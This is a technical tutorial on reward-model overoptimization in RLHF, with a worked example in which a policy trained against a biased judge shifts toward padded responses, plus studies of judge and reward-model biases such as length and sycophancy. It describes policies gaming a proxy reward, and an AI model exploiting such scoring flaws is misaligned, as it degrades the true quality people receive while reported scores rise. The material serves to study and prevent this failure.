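# How a policy trained on a cheap proxy reward leaves the region its true labels cover, and how to prevent it

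## The setting, the failure and a worked example

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. People read pairs of responses to the same prompt and mark the better one in each pair. Engineers fit a scoring model to those marks, and a training algorithm then changes the language model so that its responses score higher. Engineers use the scoring model because human judgment costs too much to use directly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) puts a typical run at thousands or even millions of batches of responses. An expert can carefully grade only a few hundred responses.

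Most of the training uses a proxy score, and a small number of expert judgments check that score. But training moves the model toward responses that score well, including some that were rare when the experts did their grading. If the proxy score is wrong about those responses, almost no expert judgments exist to expose the error, and the model keeps producing more such responses.

### Policies, proxies and true labels

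In reinforcement learning, the policy $\pi$ is the model being trained. For a language model, it is a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage of training. The true reward $R(x,y)$ is the quality people actually want, and a true label is an expensive expert judgment of that quality for one response.

The proxy reward $r(x,y)$ is the cheap score, and it usually comes from a reward model or a judge. A reward model is a network trained on preference data to output a number, and a judge is a language model prompted to score or compare responses. The standard way to train a reward model uses the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 with probability $e^{r_1}/(e^{r_1}+e^{r_2})$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the responses' scores. Training looks for the scores that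 best predict the recorded choices. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores.

The labeled distribution is the distribution of responses that received true labels, and the policy distribution is the one the current policy produces. Coverage is how much of the policy distribution the labeled distribution contains.

There are two common ways to push a policy toward high proxy reward. Best-of-n sampling leaves the model's parameters alone: it draws n responses, scores each with the proxy and returns the top scorer. Policy-gradient training changes the parameters $\theta$. It samples responses, scores them, and makes each one more or less likely according to its advantage $A$, the amount by which its score beats a baseline:

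$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) estimates the baseline with a second learned network and limits how far a single update can move the policy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) replaces that network by sampling several responses to the same prompt and using their average score as the baseline.

### The objective and its solution

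With nothing to hold it back, this kind of training heads for whatever response scores highest. Engineers therefore charge the policy for leaving the reference. The charge is the KL divergence, which is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and its unit is the nat. Lambert describes this KL penalty as the restraint in most RLHF implementations as of 2026. With a weight $\beta$ on the penalty, the objective is

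$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

This problem has an exact solution. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), a paper on training from preferences without a separate reward model, gives a short derivation: divide the objective by $-\beta$, and it becomes the KL divergence between $\pi$ and one particular distribution, plus a term that does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two arguments are identical, so the best policy is that distribution:

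$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

$Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. The odds between any two responses $a$ and $b$ equal their odds under the reference policy times $\exp\left((r_a-r_b)/\beta\right)$, where $r_a$ and $r_b$ are their proxy scores. The true reward $R$ does not appear in the formula. A gap of 0.25 in the proxy multiplies the odds by about 12 when $\beta$ is 0.1, and by about 148 when $\beta$ is 0.05.

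Real training runs stop short of this optimum or fluctuate around it, but the objective still pushes the policy toward it, and we can easily compute the failure at the optimum.

### Where the setting comes from

The idea of combining rare true labels with plentiful proxy scores dates from 2016, when it was called semi-supervised reinforcement learning. Paul Christiano sketched it in an informal essay, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda he co-wrote, draws heavily on it. The agenda defines it as a setting in which the agent (the system in training) sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes but is judged on all of them.

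The running example in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is a robot that cleans an office. The true objective is how happy a user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody can do that inspection for every training episode, so training has to rely on signals that are easier to obtain, such as whether any dirt is visible. The paper proposes using the true objective a few times and an imperfect proxy many times, and it lists "learning the conditions under which those proxies are valid" as an important subtask. When there is a mess under the rug, for example, visible dirt is no longer a valid proxy.

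Finn, Yu and colleagues (2016) formally stated the problem in *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*. They divided the world into a limited set of environments where someone can evaluate the reward and a much larger set where nobody can. For example, a self-driving car might have a reward on closed courses but not on city streets. Their definition draws both sets from the same distribution, as in ordinary semi-supervised learning. They warned that a system may still meet different states in the two sets, and that a reward function fitted on the labeled set may not carry over to the other. The same-distribution assumption is much harder to justify for a language model trained against a judge. It can hold at the first step, when the policy still equals the reference, but every later update changes which responses the policy produces.

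In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots using human feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environment. Contractors compared pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long. An average pair took them three to five seconds, and a whole task took between half an hour and five hours of human time. The reward model was trained alongside the policy on clips of its current behavior, so new labels covered that behavior as it changed. The researchers found that collecting feedback this way kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward, a protection that a team loses if it collects all its labels before training starts.

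### The curve that turns down

Observing the failure as it happens requires the true reward at every stage of optimization, and human labels are too expensive for that. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, held back a tenth of the pairs for validation, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimized policies against the proxies, using best-of-n and PPO, and measured the gold score along the way.

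The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it for a while, levelled off and fell. Researchers call this overoptimization: further optimization that raises the proxy reward while the true reward drops. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed two simple curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

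The coefficients $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the proxy. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = a/2b$ for best-of-n and at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ for reinforcement learning, so a smaller $b$ lets optimization go further before it starts to do harm. Larger proxies had smaller $b$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n form using data with n up to 1,000, then tested its predictions at n = 60,000.

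Gao and colleagues also found that reward models of every size did barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. With a policy five times larger, gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty acted like early stopping, halting the policy sooner along the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence without lifting the curve. They cautioned that this finding might depend on their training settings.

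These results all came from GPT-3-era models. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000. The best gold reward that optimization could reach grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy, that form explained 99.2% of the variation, against 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$, but plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is still uncertain. Under the paper's theory, the KL divergence should grow in proportion to $\log M$. That growth is slow, since increasing $M$ 500-fold, the full range of the experiment, only about doubles $\log M$.

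Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted samples from the reference policy and did not train a policy. In both studies, the "truth" is a model. An error that people and reward models share would not show up in either study.

### Three kinds of response

An example small enough to check by hand shows the mechanism. Suppose every response to a family of prompts is short, medium or long-padded, where padding is text that adds length but no content. Experts labeled 200 responses written by the reference policy, and the number of labels in each class was proportional to how often the policy produces that class.

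| Class | Reference share | True reward $R$ | Judge score $r$ | Expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 70% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 140 |
| Medium | 28% | 0.60 | 0.70 | 56 |
| Long-padded | 2% | 0.30 | 0.95 | 4 |

The judge scores short responses accurately, medium ones slightly too high and padded ones far too high. Length is a spurious feature here, meaning that it correlates with quality in the data but doesn't cause it. Among 98% of the reference policy's responses, longer ones are better. Gao and colleagues use the same case to explain the downturn they found. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model can learn that longer is better everywhere, including at lengths where it no longer is. They had also seen optimized policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

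Before training, the judge's average score is 0.565 and the true average is 0.524. For training at $\beta = 0.1$, the solution formula gives the short class a weight of $0.70\,e^{5} = 103.9$, the medium class $0.28\,e^{7} = 307.1$ and the long-padded class $0.02\,e^{9.5} = 267.2$. Dividing each weight by the sum of the three gives the new shares. The same calculation works for other values of $\beta$.

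| Training | Short | Medium | Long-padded | Judge's average | True average | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 28.0% | 2.0% | 0.565 | 0.524 | 0 |
| $\beta = 0.4$ | 57.2% | 37.7% | 5.0% | 0.598 | 0.528 | 0.04 |
| $\beta = 0.2$ | 42.4% | 46.1% | 11.5% | 0.644 | 0.523 | 0.22 |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 15.3% | 45.3% | 39.4% | 0.768 | 0.466 | 1.16 |
| $\beta = 0.05$ | 0.4% | 8.6% | 91.0% | 0.927 | 0.327 | 3.35 |

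The true average rises slightly at first, to 0.528, because training first replaces short responses with medium ones. Then padded responses come to dominate, and the average falls well below its starting point. An engineer who watches only the judge's column sees the score improve in every row.

Best-of-n fails in the same way. With n = 4 the true average rises to 0.553, since a set of four usually contains a medium response and seldom a padded one. At n = 16 it falls to 0.517. At n = 64, 73% of sets contain at least one padded response, which the judge always picks, and the true average falls to 0.382.

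Four of the 200 expert labels went to a class that made up 2% of the output at the time, so its share of the labels was proportionate. At $\beta = 0.1$ that class makes up 39% of the output, almost twenty times its earlier share, and those four labels are still the only expert evidence about it. The 140 labels on short responses, most of the budget, now cover 15% of the output. The coverage coefficient $C(\pi)$ is the ratio of a class's current share to its earlier share, averaged over everything the policy writes.

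Four labels are enough to reveal the judge's error on padded responses if someone sorts the labels by class, because they average 0.30 where the judge gives 0.95. The example supplies the classes, but in practice someone first has to suspect padding, and the overall figures give no reason to. Across the 200 labeled responses, the judge scores 0.041 higher than the experts on average, which makes it look like a decent judge.

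### Noise, uniform bias and concentrated bias

Not every error in a proxy does this kind of damage. Two other faults look similar from a distance and call for different treatment.

Random noise is the mildest kind of error. Christiano and colleagues allowed for it in their reward model by assuming that a human rater answers at random 10% of the time. Suppose the judge gave each response its true reward plus an independent random error, with the same spread in all three classes. Training would then favor the responses in each class that happened to be scored too high, but it would favor them by the same factor in every class. At $\beta = 0.1$ the shares would go to 47.8% short, 52.0% medium and 0.2% long-padded, the same as if the policy were trained on the true reward. The true average would rise to 0.552. The only problem would be that the judge's average overstated the gain.

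Gao and colleagues put this more generally. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions, then each extra point of proxy reward brings an expected

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{true reward}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

points of true reward. That fraction can be small, but it is never negative. So noise of this sort slows progress and cannot turn the curve down. (Noise with much heavier tails falls outside the result.) Their own experiment supports the point, since the gold model always marked the response with the higher gold score as the better one. The labels contained no random errors, and the gold reward fell anyway. They put most of the decline down to the policy leaving the region where the reward model had training data, though they offer this as an expectation and did not isolate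 it.

More labels reduce the effect of noise, wherever they come from, because independent errors average out. When Aouad and colleagues added noise to their comparisons, 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differed from the noiseless ones. The best reachable gold reward still grew with the amount of data in the same way, though the fit was slightly looser.

A uniform bias in the judge's scores doesn't affect training. If the judge adds 0.2 to every score, each weight in the solution formula and the normalizer $Z(x)$ grow by the same factor, $e^{0.2/\beta}$, so the policy doesn't change. *RLVF* (2024), a paper on learning from verbal feedback, uses this fact to drop a constant from its derivation, and the constant may differ from prompt to prompt. Reward models fitted to comparisons have no natural zero, so Gao and colleagues recentered theirs before comparing them. The bias is misleading only if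 someone reads the judge's average score as an absolute measure of quality.

For the same reason, the most obvious correction also fails. A correction is an adjustment to the proxy that engineers fit on true labels to remove a known bias. Because the judge's scores are 0.041 too high on average, a team could subtract 0.041 from every score. The average error on the labeled responses would drop to zero, but training would still produce the same policy, including its padding.

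The harmful fault is a bias that varies between responses and is largest where there are few labels. The judge's error is zero on short responses, 0.10 on medium ones and 0.65 on long-padded ones, and training shifts the policy toward the long-padded ones. At $\beta = 0.1$ this raises the average error from 0.041 to 0.30, although the judge doesn't change.

The judge's rankings deteriorate even faster. When two responses of different classes come from the reference policy, the judge and the experts agree on which is better 91% of the time, because nearly all such pairs contain a short response and a medium one. Agreement falls to 23% when the pair comes from the trained policy. Labeling another 200 of the reference policy's responses would add about four padded ones, so the measured agreement would stay near 91%.

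## Measuring the judge's biases before training

In the worked example, someone would notice the judge's error from the four labels on padded responses only if they already suspected padding. Before training starts, a team can list the features that its judge might wrongly reward, measure how strongly the judge responds to each one, and decide whether to correct for it. Comparisons from a cheap judge cost almost nothing, but fitting a statistical model with a bias term to them fails no matter how many the team collects.

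### Why comparisons alone can't separate quality from bias

To measure a bias, engineers split the Bradley–Terry score of response $i$ into a quality $\theta_i$ and a bias $c\,x_i$, where $x_i$ is a feature such as length and $c$ is the weight the judge gives it. When the judge sees response $a$ first and response $b$ second, the model is

$$\Pr(\text{judge prefers } a) = \sigma\big(\theta_a - \theta_b + c\,(x_a - x_b) + \kappa\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

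The term $\kappa$ is the judge's preference for whichever response comes first. The team fits all these parameters to the judge's verdicts, takes $c$ as the size of the bias, and treats the $\theta_i$ as quality with that bias removed.

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves that this reading is wrong. For any number $\delta$, we can add $\delta x_i$ to the quality of every response and subtract $\delta$ from $c$ without changing any comparison probability. The new qualities add $\delta(x_a - x_b)$ to the expression in brackets, and the new coefficient subtracts the same amount. Any value of $c$ therefore fits the verdicts equally well, provided the qualities shift to match. The verdicts determine only $\kappa$ and the sum $\theta_i + c\,x_i$, called the apparent quality. The position term does not have this problem because a team can show the same pair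 in both orders.

In the worked example, let $x$ be 1 for padded responses and 0 for the others, and treat the judge's scores as Bradley–Terry scores. Judging by its comparisons, a padded response has an apparent quality of 0.95. This result fits equally well with an unbiased judge ($c = 0$) and a true quality of 0.95, or with a bias of $c = 0.65$ and a true quality of 0.30. The second explanation is correct, but only the expert labels provide evidence for it.

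Xu and colleagues also checked how much evidence real verdicts provide about $c$. For each candidate value, they refitted all the qualities and recorded the best log-likelihood. If the verdicts were evidence for one value, the log-likelihood would drop on either side of it. Across 48 pools of responses, judged by four open-weight models, it varied by 0.0000 nats. It was just as flat for the largest pools, which had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest. The mathematics is old, and Xu and colleagues say it would not surprise a psychometrician, but people who debias language-model judges have been reporting $c$ as if they had measured it.

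Software still prints a value for $c$ because the fit includes a prior, which is an assumption about which values are likely before any data arrive. With the usual priors centered on zero, the estimate is

$$\hat{c} = \frac{\lambda N\,\mathrm{Cov}(\phi, x)}{\lambda N\,\mathrm{Var}(x) + \tau^{-2}}$$

where $\phi$ is apparent quality, $N$ is the number of responses, and $\lambda$ and $\tau^{-2}$ set the strength of the priors on quality and on bias. When $\tau^{-2}$ is small, this is the slope of a regression of apparent quality on the feature. The method counts everything that rises with length as bias, which is correct only if true quality has no correlation with length.

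### When the correction does harm

That assumption often fails. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, the correction helped steadily less as the correlation between the feature and true quality grew, and eventually it did harm. The correlation at which harm began ranged from 0.22 to 0.60. It was lower when the judge's true bias was weak or the pool was small, and higher when the bias was strong. Xu and colleagues warn against using any of these values as a threshold on a new task, and a team would also need true labels to compute the correlation.

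On real data, correcting for a bias can help or hurt. In SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human grades, longer summaries tend to be better. Correcting for length cut top-k recall, the share of the truly best items that a ranking places in its top k, from 0.52 to 0.43. LLMBar contains pairs of answers in which the worse one was designed to look attractive. On one of its adversarial subsets, a correction for length and formatting raised agreement with the human labels from 0.58 to 0.86. But that correction was learned from human labels, so the result doesn't show what comparisons alone can do.

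The worked example falls in the doubtful range. With the three classes coded as lengths 0, 1 and 2, length correlates with true reward at 0.44 across the reference policy's responses. The regression slope of the judge's score on length is 0.21 per step. Subtracting 0.21 per step from the scores leaves short responses at 0.50, medium ones at 0.49 and padded ones at 0.54. The correction removes the real advantage of medium responses, and padded responses still score highest.

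### Rendering the same content at two lengths

One way out is to change what the judge compares:

1. Write each piece of content in two versions, one terse and one elaborated, without adding or removing any claim.
2. Have the judge compare every pair in both orders, including the two versions of the same content.
3. Fit the model with a single shared quality for both versions.

When the judge compares two versions of the same content, their qualities cancel, so the log-odds of its choice depend only on $c$ and $\kappa$. The trick with $\delta$ no longer works, because it would give the two versions different qualities, and in this model they must have the same quality.

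Xu and colleagues built such pairs from lists of true and false statements, and padded them with authoritative-sounding clauses that added no content. They varied $c$ by up to one unit either side of its best estimate and measured the range of the log-likelihood. The range was 10.8 nats with 8 pieces of content and 172.7 nats with 40. When they analyzed the same verdicts without the pairing, the range was again 0.0000.

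Paired rendering measures how much the judge's score changes when a response is rewritten. That change equals the judge's bias only if the rewriting doesn't affect true quality. It didn't in the experiment, where quality was defined as the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. But human readers may dislike padding, so adding it could lower true quality. Suppose the padded responses in the worked example are short ones with filler added, and the filler raises the judge's score from 0.50 to 0.95 but lowers the experts' score from 0.50 to 0.30. The judge's error on the padded responses is then 0.65, and paired rendering would detect only 0.45 of it.

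The result of a length-bias test also depends on the kind of padding used. GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborated answer in every pair with equal content, but it penalized answers padded with obvious filler. A team that tested only obvious filler would wrongly conclude that this judge has no bias toward longer answers.

### Testing a correction on trusted labels

The other way out leaves the comparisons as they are and spends a few true labels on a yes-or-no decision:

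1. Get trusted verdicts on a small set of pairs, from experts or from a much stronger judge.
2. Fit the cheap judge's comparisons twice, with the bias term and without it.
3. Enable the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with the trusted verdicts at least as well as the uncorrected one.

Xu and colleagues ran this test on 60 pools from five judges, drawing 100 random label sets for each pool. With 5 labels, the test enabled a harmful correction in 2 of 6,000 decisions. With 10 or more it never did, although with only 60 pools the true rate could still be as high as 6%. The test more often blocked corrections that would have helped. It enabled only 34% of them with 10 labels and 59% with 40. A pass with 10 labels is therefore good evidence for a correction, but a failure is only weak evidence against it.

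The labeled pairs also have to differ in the suspected feature. About half of the answers in these experiments were elaborated, so random pairs often contained one of each kind. In the worked example, only 2% of the reference policy's responses are padded. Ten random pairs would include no padded responses about two-thirds of the time, and the test then couldn't measure any bias related to padding. The team should instead pick pairs with one padded and one unpadded response.

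### How much the bias varies between judges

The same study compared fifteen judges on a task with a known answer. Each pool held 30 short overviews of the Moon, five of which had no false statements, and the judge had to identify those five through comparisons. Elaboration was almost uncorrelated with quality, which favors the correction.

| Judge | Pools | Recall, uncorrected | Recall, corrected |
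|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 3 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 10 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 5 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Phi-4 | 10 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Five cheap judges gained 0.20 to 0.32, but only the gains for Llama and Qwen are statistically significant. The other three judges had five pools or fewer, too few for the exact test to reach significance. Seven stronger judges, including the last two in the table, found all five answers without help, which left no room for improvement. Each had only one to three pools, and these may have been too easy to expose a bias.

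Correcting a judge for a preference for elaboration that it doesn't have lowers its recall. Recall fell for Claude Haiku 4.5, which slightly preferred brevity, and it fell from 0.86 to 0.79 for a simulated judge with no bias. The standard remedy for position bias is to show each pair in both orders and take a majority vote. This did not correct the preference for elaboration, and average recall on the biased judges stayed at 0.61.

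### Biases that persist in strong reward models

Reward models also need to be tested for bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent reward models at or near the top of a public accuracy leaderboard, and an older one built on the DeBERTa language model. Most of its tests change one property of an answer whose correctness is known, so they resemble paired rendering more than a regression.

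The length test used grade-school math problems and paired an incorrect answer with a correct one, which was written either concisely (171 words on average) or verbosely (477 words). A reward model without a length bias should pick the correct answer equally often in both cases. The DeBERTa model picked it 49.5% of the time when it was concise and 83.7% when it was verbose, showing the familiar bias toward long answers. The four newer models picked the correct answer less often when it was verbose. The worst of them, from the Allen Institute for AI, fell from 81.2% to 56.2%. The developers of these models had curated their data to remove the preference for long answers, and they seem to have overcorrected. A team that assumes its reward model favors long answers and subtracts a length penalty could therefore make the bias worse.

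The other biases also survive in recent models:

- **Overconfidence.** When a correct answer opened with "I'm not entirely sure", accuracy against an incorrect but direct answer fell by 22.6 percentage points on average.
- **Answer order.** Accuracy depended on where the correct option stood in a list. The DeBERTa model favored the last option and the newer models favored the first.
- **Sycophancy.** The researchers kept only questions that a reward model could answer correctly, then added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt. The models preferred the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time.
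- **Model-specific style.** Rewards rose or fell with how typical a response was of one language model compared with nine others. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size and reached 0.37.

The style result is weaker than the others because it is a correlation across existing responses. Text typical of a capable model may also be better, so the correlation, like the Bradley–Terry fit, cannot separate quality from bias.

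Fein and colleagues propose a repair that they call mechanistic reward shaping. A reward model turns a response into a vector of activations $h$ and computes the score from it. The researchers average these vectors over answers that have the feature and over answers that lack it. The difference between the averages, scaled to length one, is a direction $p$, known as a linear probe. They then remove the part of each vector that lies along it:

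$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the whole component. The repair needs a few hundred examples and no retraining. It raised the Allen model's accuracy on verbose correct answers from 56.2% to 75.5% and brought the average penalty for hedging close to zero. Removing the length direction lowered average accuracy on the leaderboard's benchmark by 0.8 points. Answer-order bias shrank in some models but not in others.

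The repair did not work for sycophancy. On math questions, removing the agreement direction from the Allen model reduced its agreement with users who were right when the model was wrong from 96.3% to 27.6%, but increased its agreement with users who were wrong from 75.6% to 88.7%. Helpful and harmful agreement apparently share a direction, so removing a single direction cannot separate them. None of these experiments trained a policy against a repaired model.

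The same study shows that whether a correction appears to work can depend on how the bias is measured. An existing length calibration, fitted across all prompts together, cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across pooled responses to different prompts. Among responses to the same prompt, the average correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.116. The probe reduced this within-prompt correlation to 0.035. Best-of-n and GRPO both compare responses to the same prompt, so the within-prompt correlation is the one that predicts what training will favor.

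### A benchmark with twelve types of bias

JudgeBiasBench, the benchmark in *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026), covers twelve types of bias to check for. Seven concern the surface of a response: length, citations of authority, attractive formatting, assertiveness, flattery, emotional tone and needless detail. Two come from the surrounding text, such as a claim that most people prefer one answer. The other three are the order of the responses, gender cues and race cues.

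The benchmark starts from pairs of responses that people have already ranked. For the surface biases, a language model rewrites the better response to weaken the feature being tested and the worse one to strengthen it, and a second model discards pairs whose true ranking may have changed. The main measure is the bias sensitivity rate, the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the change, so errors the judge already made don't count as bias.

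Across eighteen judges, all from 2025 or earlier, the overall rate ranged from 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42.4% for Prometheus-7B-V2.0, a model fine-tuned for judging. Rates also differed widely by type of bias. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, changed 3.6% of its correct verdicts in response to fake authority and 20.4% in response to formatting.

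Ordinary accuracy doesn't reveal these differences. Before any alteration, that Skywork model ranked 83.0% of pairs correctly and a reward model from the Allen Institute ranked 83.1%, but their bias sensitivity rates were 11.4% and 23.3%. The real gap in bias is probably wider, because the rate ignores verdicts that change from wrong to right. The Skywork model's verdicts changed from right to wrong 288 times and from wrong to right 243 times, which looks more like instability than a consistent bias. The Allen model's changed 588 and 161 times, respectively.

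Zhou and colleagues also trained judges on altered pairs of this kind. For a reward model based on Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 12.2%, compared with 33.3% after ordinary training. The training and test pairs used the same list of biases, so the result doesn't show how such a judge would perform on a bias missing from the list.

### Accuracy on the policy's own responses

Benchmark pairs usually come from other models, but during training the judge scores only what the policy writes. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measured how much this difference matters by training several reward models that varied in how many of their training pairs came from the policy itself, a 2.8-billion-parameter language model. A separate reward model stood in for the true reward, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

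| Training pairs for the reward model | Accuracy on benchmark-style pairs | Accuracy on the policy's own pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All from other models | 76.2% | 58.7% |
| Half from the policy | 75.8% | 64.0% |
| All from the policy | 63.0% | 66.0% |

A team choosing by the middle column would pick the first reward model, which is the worst of the three on the responses it will score. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this profile were poor at training policies and tended to cause overoptimization. One likely reason for the gap is that responses from different models differ in many obvious ways, while two responses from the same policy are similar, so the reward model has to rely on finer distinctions.

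Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. If a judge gives nearly equal scores to everything the policy writes, the advantages are near zero and the policy learns almost nothing. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the variance of the scores over the starting policy's responses. In their experiments, a reward model that ranked responses perfectly but scored them close together raised the true reward more slowly than less accurate models did.

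"The policy's own responses" here means its responses before training. In the worked example, the judge's agreement with the experts collapses after training. The team can preview that decline with little effort by using best-of-n sampling. If it draws 64 responses to each of 20 prompts and sends the experts the response the judge scores highest for each prompt, about 14 or 15 of the 20 will be padded, compared with four in a random sample of 200.

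### What to record before training

A team should write down the following while the policy still equals the reference policy, so that it has something to compare against later:

1. The exact version of the judge and its prompt. Vendors sometimes change the model behind an unchanged name.
2. For each suspected feature, how often the judge prefers the version that has it when the content is the same, with both orders shown.
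3. How many expert labels fall on responses with that feature, and the average gap between judge and expert on them.
4. For any correction, the result of the trusted-label test and the number of labeled pairs that differed in the feature.
5. The correlation between score and length among responses to the same prompt.
6. Agreement between judge and experts on random pairs from the policy, and separately the expert grades of the judge's best-of-n favorites.
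7. The variance of the judge's scores within each prompt.

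## Why training breaks the correlations a proxy relies on

In the worked example, true reward correlates with length at 0.44 and with the judge's score at 0.39 across the reference policy's responses. After training at $\beta = 0.1$, the correlations are −0.73 and −0.78, although only the mix of responses has changed. A correlation measured on the reference policy's responses therefore may not hold after training.

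### Observing a feature and setting it

Statisticians separate two quantities that everyday language runs together. The first is the average true reward of responses that turned out to have length $v$ when the reference policy wrote them. The second is the average true reward when something forces the length to be $v$ and otherwise leaves the causes of quality alone:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[R \mid \ell = v] \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}[R \mid do(\ell = v)]$$

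The $do$ notation comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation. Fitting a reward model to labeled responses estimates the first quantity, but we need the second when a policy writes longer responses because length raises the score. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 paper, explains reward hacking in these terms and names length, formatting and a confident tone as the features that a policy manipulates.

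Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020), in *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, illustrate the difference with a rooster. Its crow reliably predicts the sunrise until the observer moves somewhere without roosters, where the sun rises anyway. They point out that running a new policy is itself an intervention, because it sets variables that the old policy left to vary as usual.

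The two quantities sometimes agree. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, work out when they do by treating a pair of responses as a treatment given to a rater and the rater's choice as the outcome. Observed averages equal the effects of interventions under three conditions:

1. **Consistency.** The recorded choice is the one that this rater makes when shown this pair.
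2. **Unconfoundedness.** Which pair a rater sees carries no information about how that rater judges.
3. **Positivity.** Every pair has some chance of appearing in the data.

The second condition fails easily when raters write their own prompts. For example, doctors ask specialist questions, receive answers full of jargon and tend to like them, so a reward model fitted to their choices may overestimate how much other readers like jargon. Positivity can't hold for whole texts, since almost every possible response is missing from the data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar instead require that some set of features captures everything that affects the reward, and that every combination of those features occurs. If two features always occur together, no amount of data can separate their effects.

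### Effort and padding

Suppose a response can be long for two reasons. Effort $e$ adds worked-out content, and padding $u$ adds only words. Under the reference policy the two are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1, so a negative value means less than usual. Length is their sum, and quality depends on effort alone:

$$\ell = e + u, \qquad R = e$$

Length and true reward correlate because effort affects both. Length affects the proxy score but not true reward. Padding directly affects only length, so it changes the proxy score without changing true reward.

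An engineer who sees only lengths and true labels can fit a line to them. Its slope is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(R,\ell)}{\operatorname{Var}(\ell)} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(e)}{\operatorname{Var}(e)+\operatorname{Var}(u)} = \frac{1}{2}$$

The line is correct for the reference policy, under which a response two units longer than another is, on average, one unit better. But $\mathbb{E}[R \mid do(\ell = v)]$ is zero for every $v$, because length has no causal effect on true reward. In practice, a policy can only make a response longer by writing more of something, and the effect on true reward depends on what it writes.

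| How the policy adds two units of length | Predicted gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| Two units of padding | +1 | 0 |
| 0.2 units of effort, 1.8 of padding | +1 | +0.2 |
| One unit of each | +1 | +1 |
| Two units of effort | +1 | +2 |

The proxy gives all four the same reward, so training favors the easier route. Suppose the difficulty of raising average effort by $a$ is $k_e a^2/2$, and the difficulty of raising average padding by $b$ is $k_u b^2/2$. The easiest mix then gives each unit of extra length a true value of $k_u/(k_e+k_u)$. The fitted slope of 0.5 is right only if $k_e = k_u$. When $k_e = 9k_u$, the true value is 0.1, as in the second row of the table. On hard prompts, padding is probably much easier to increase than effort, because a policy that can't solve a problem can still write more about it.

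The forecast stays accurate when optimization only reweights the reference policy's responses by their score. The exact solution of the KL-penalized objective does this by multiplying each response's reference probability by a factor that depends only on its score. Here the score depends only on length, so responses of any given length keep the same mix of effort and padding. Average effort and average padding each rise by $0.5/\beta$, and the predicted gain and the true gain both equal $0.5/\beta$. Best-of-n also keeps the forecast accurate, because it only selects among the reference policy's responses by score.

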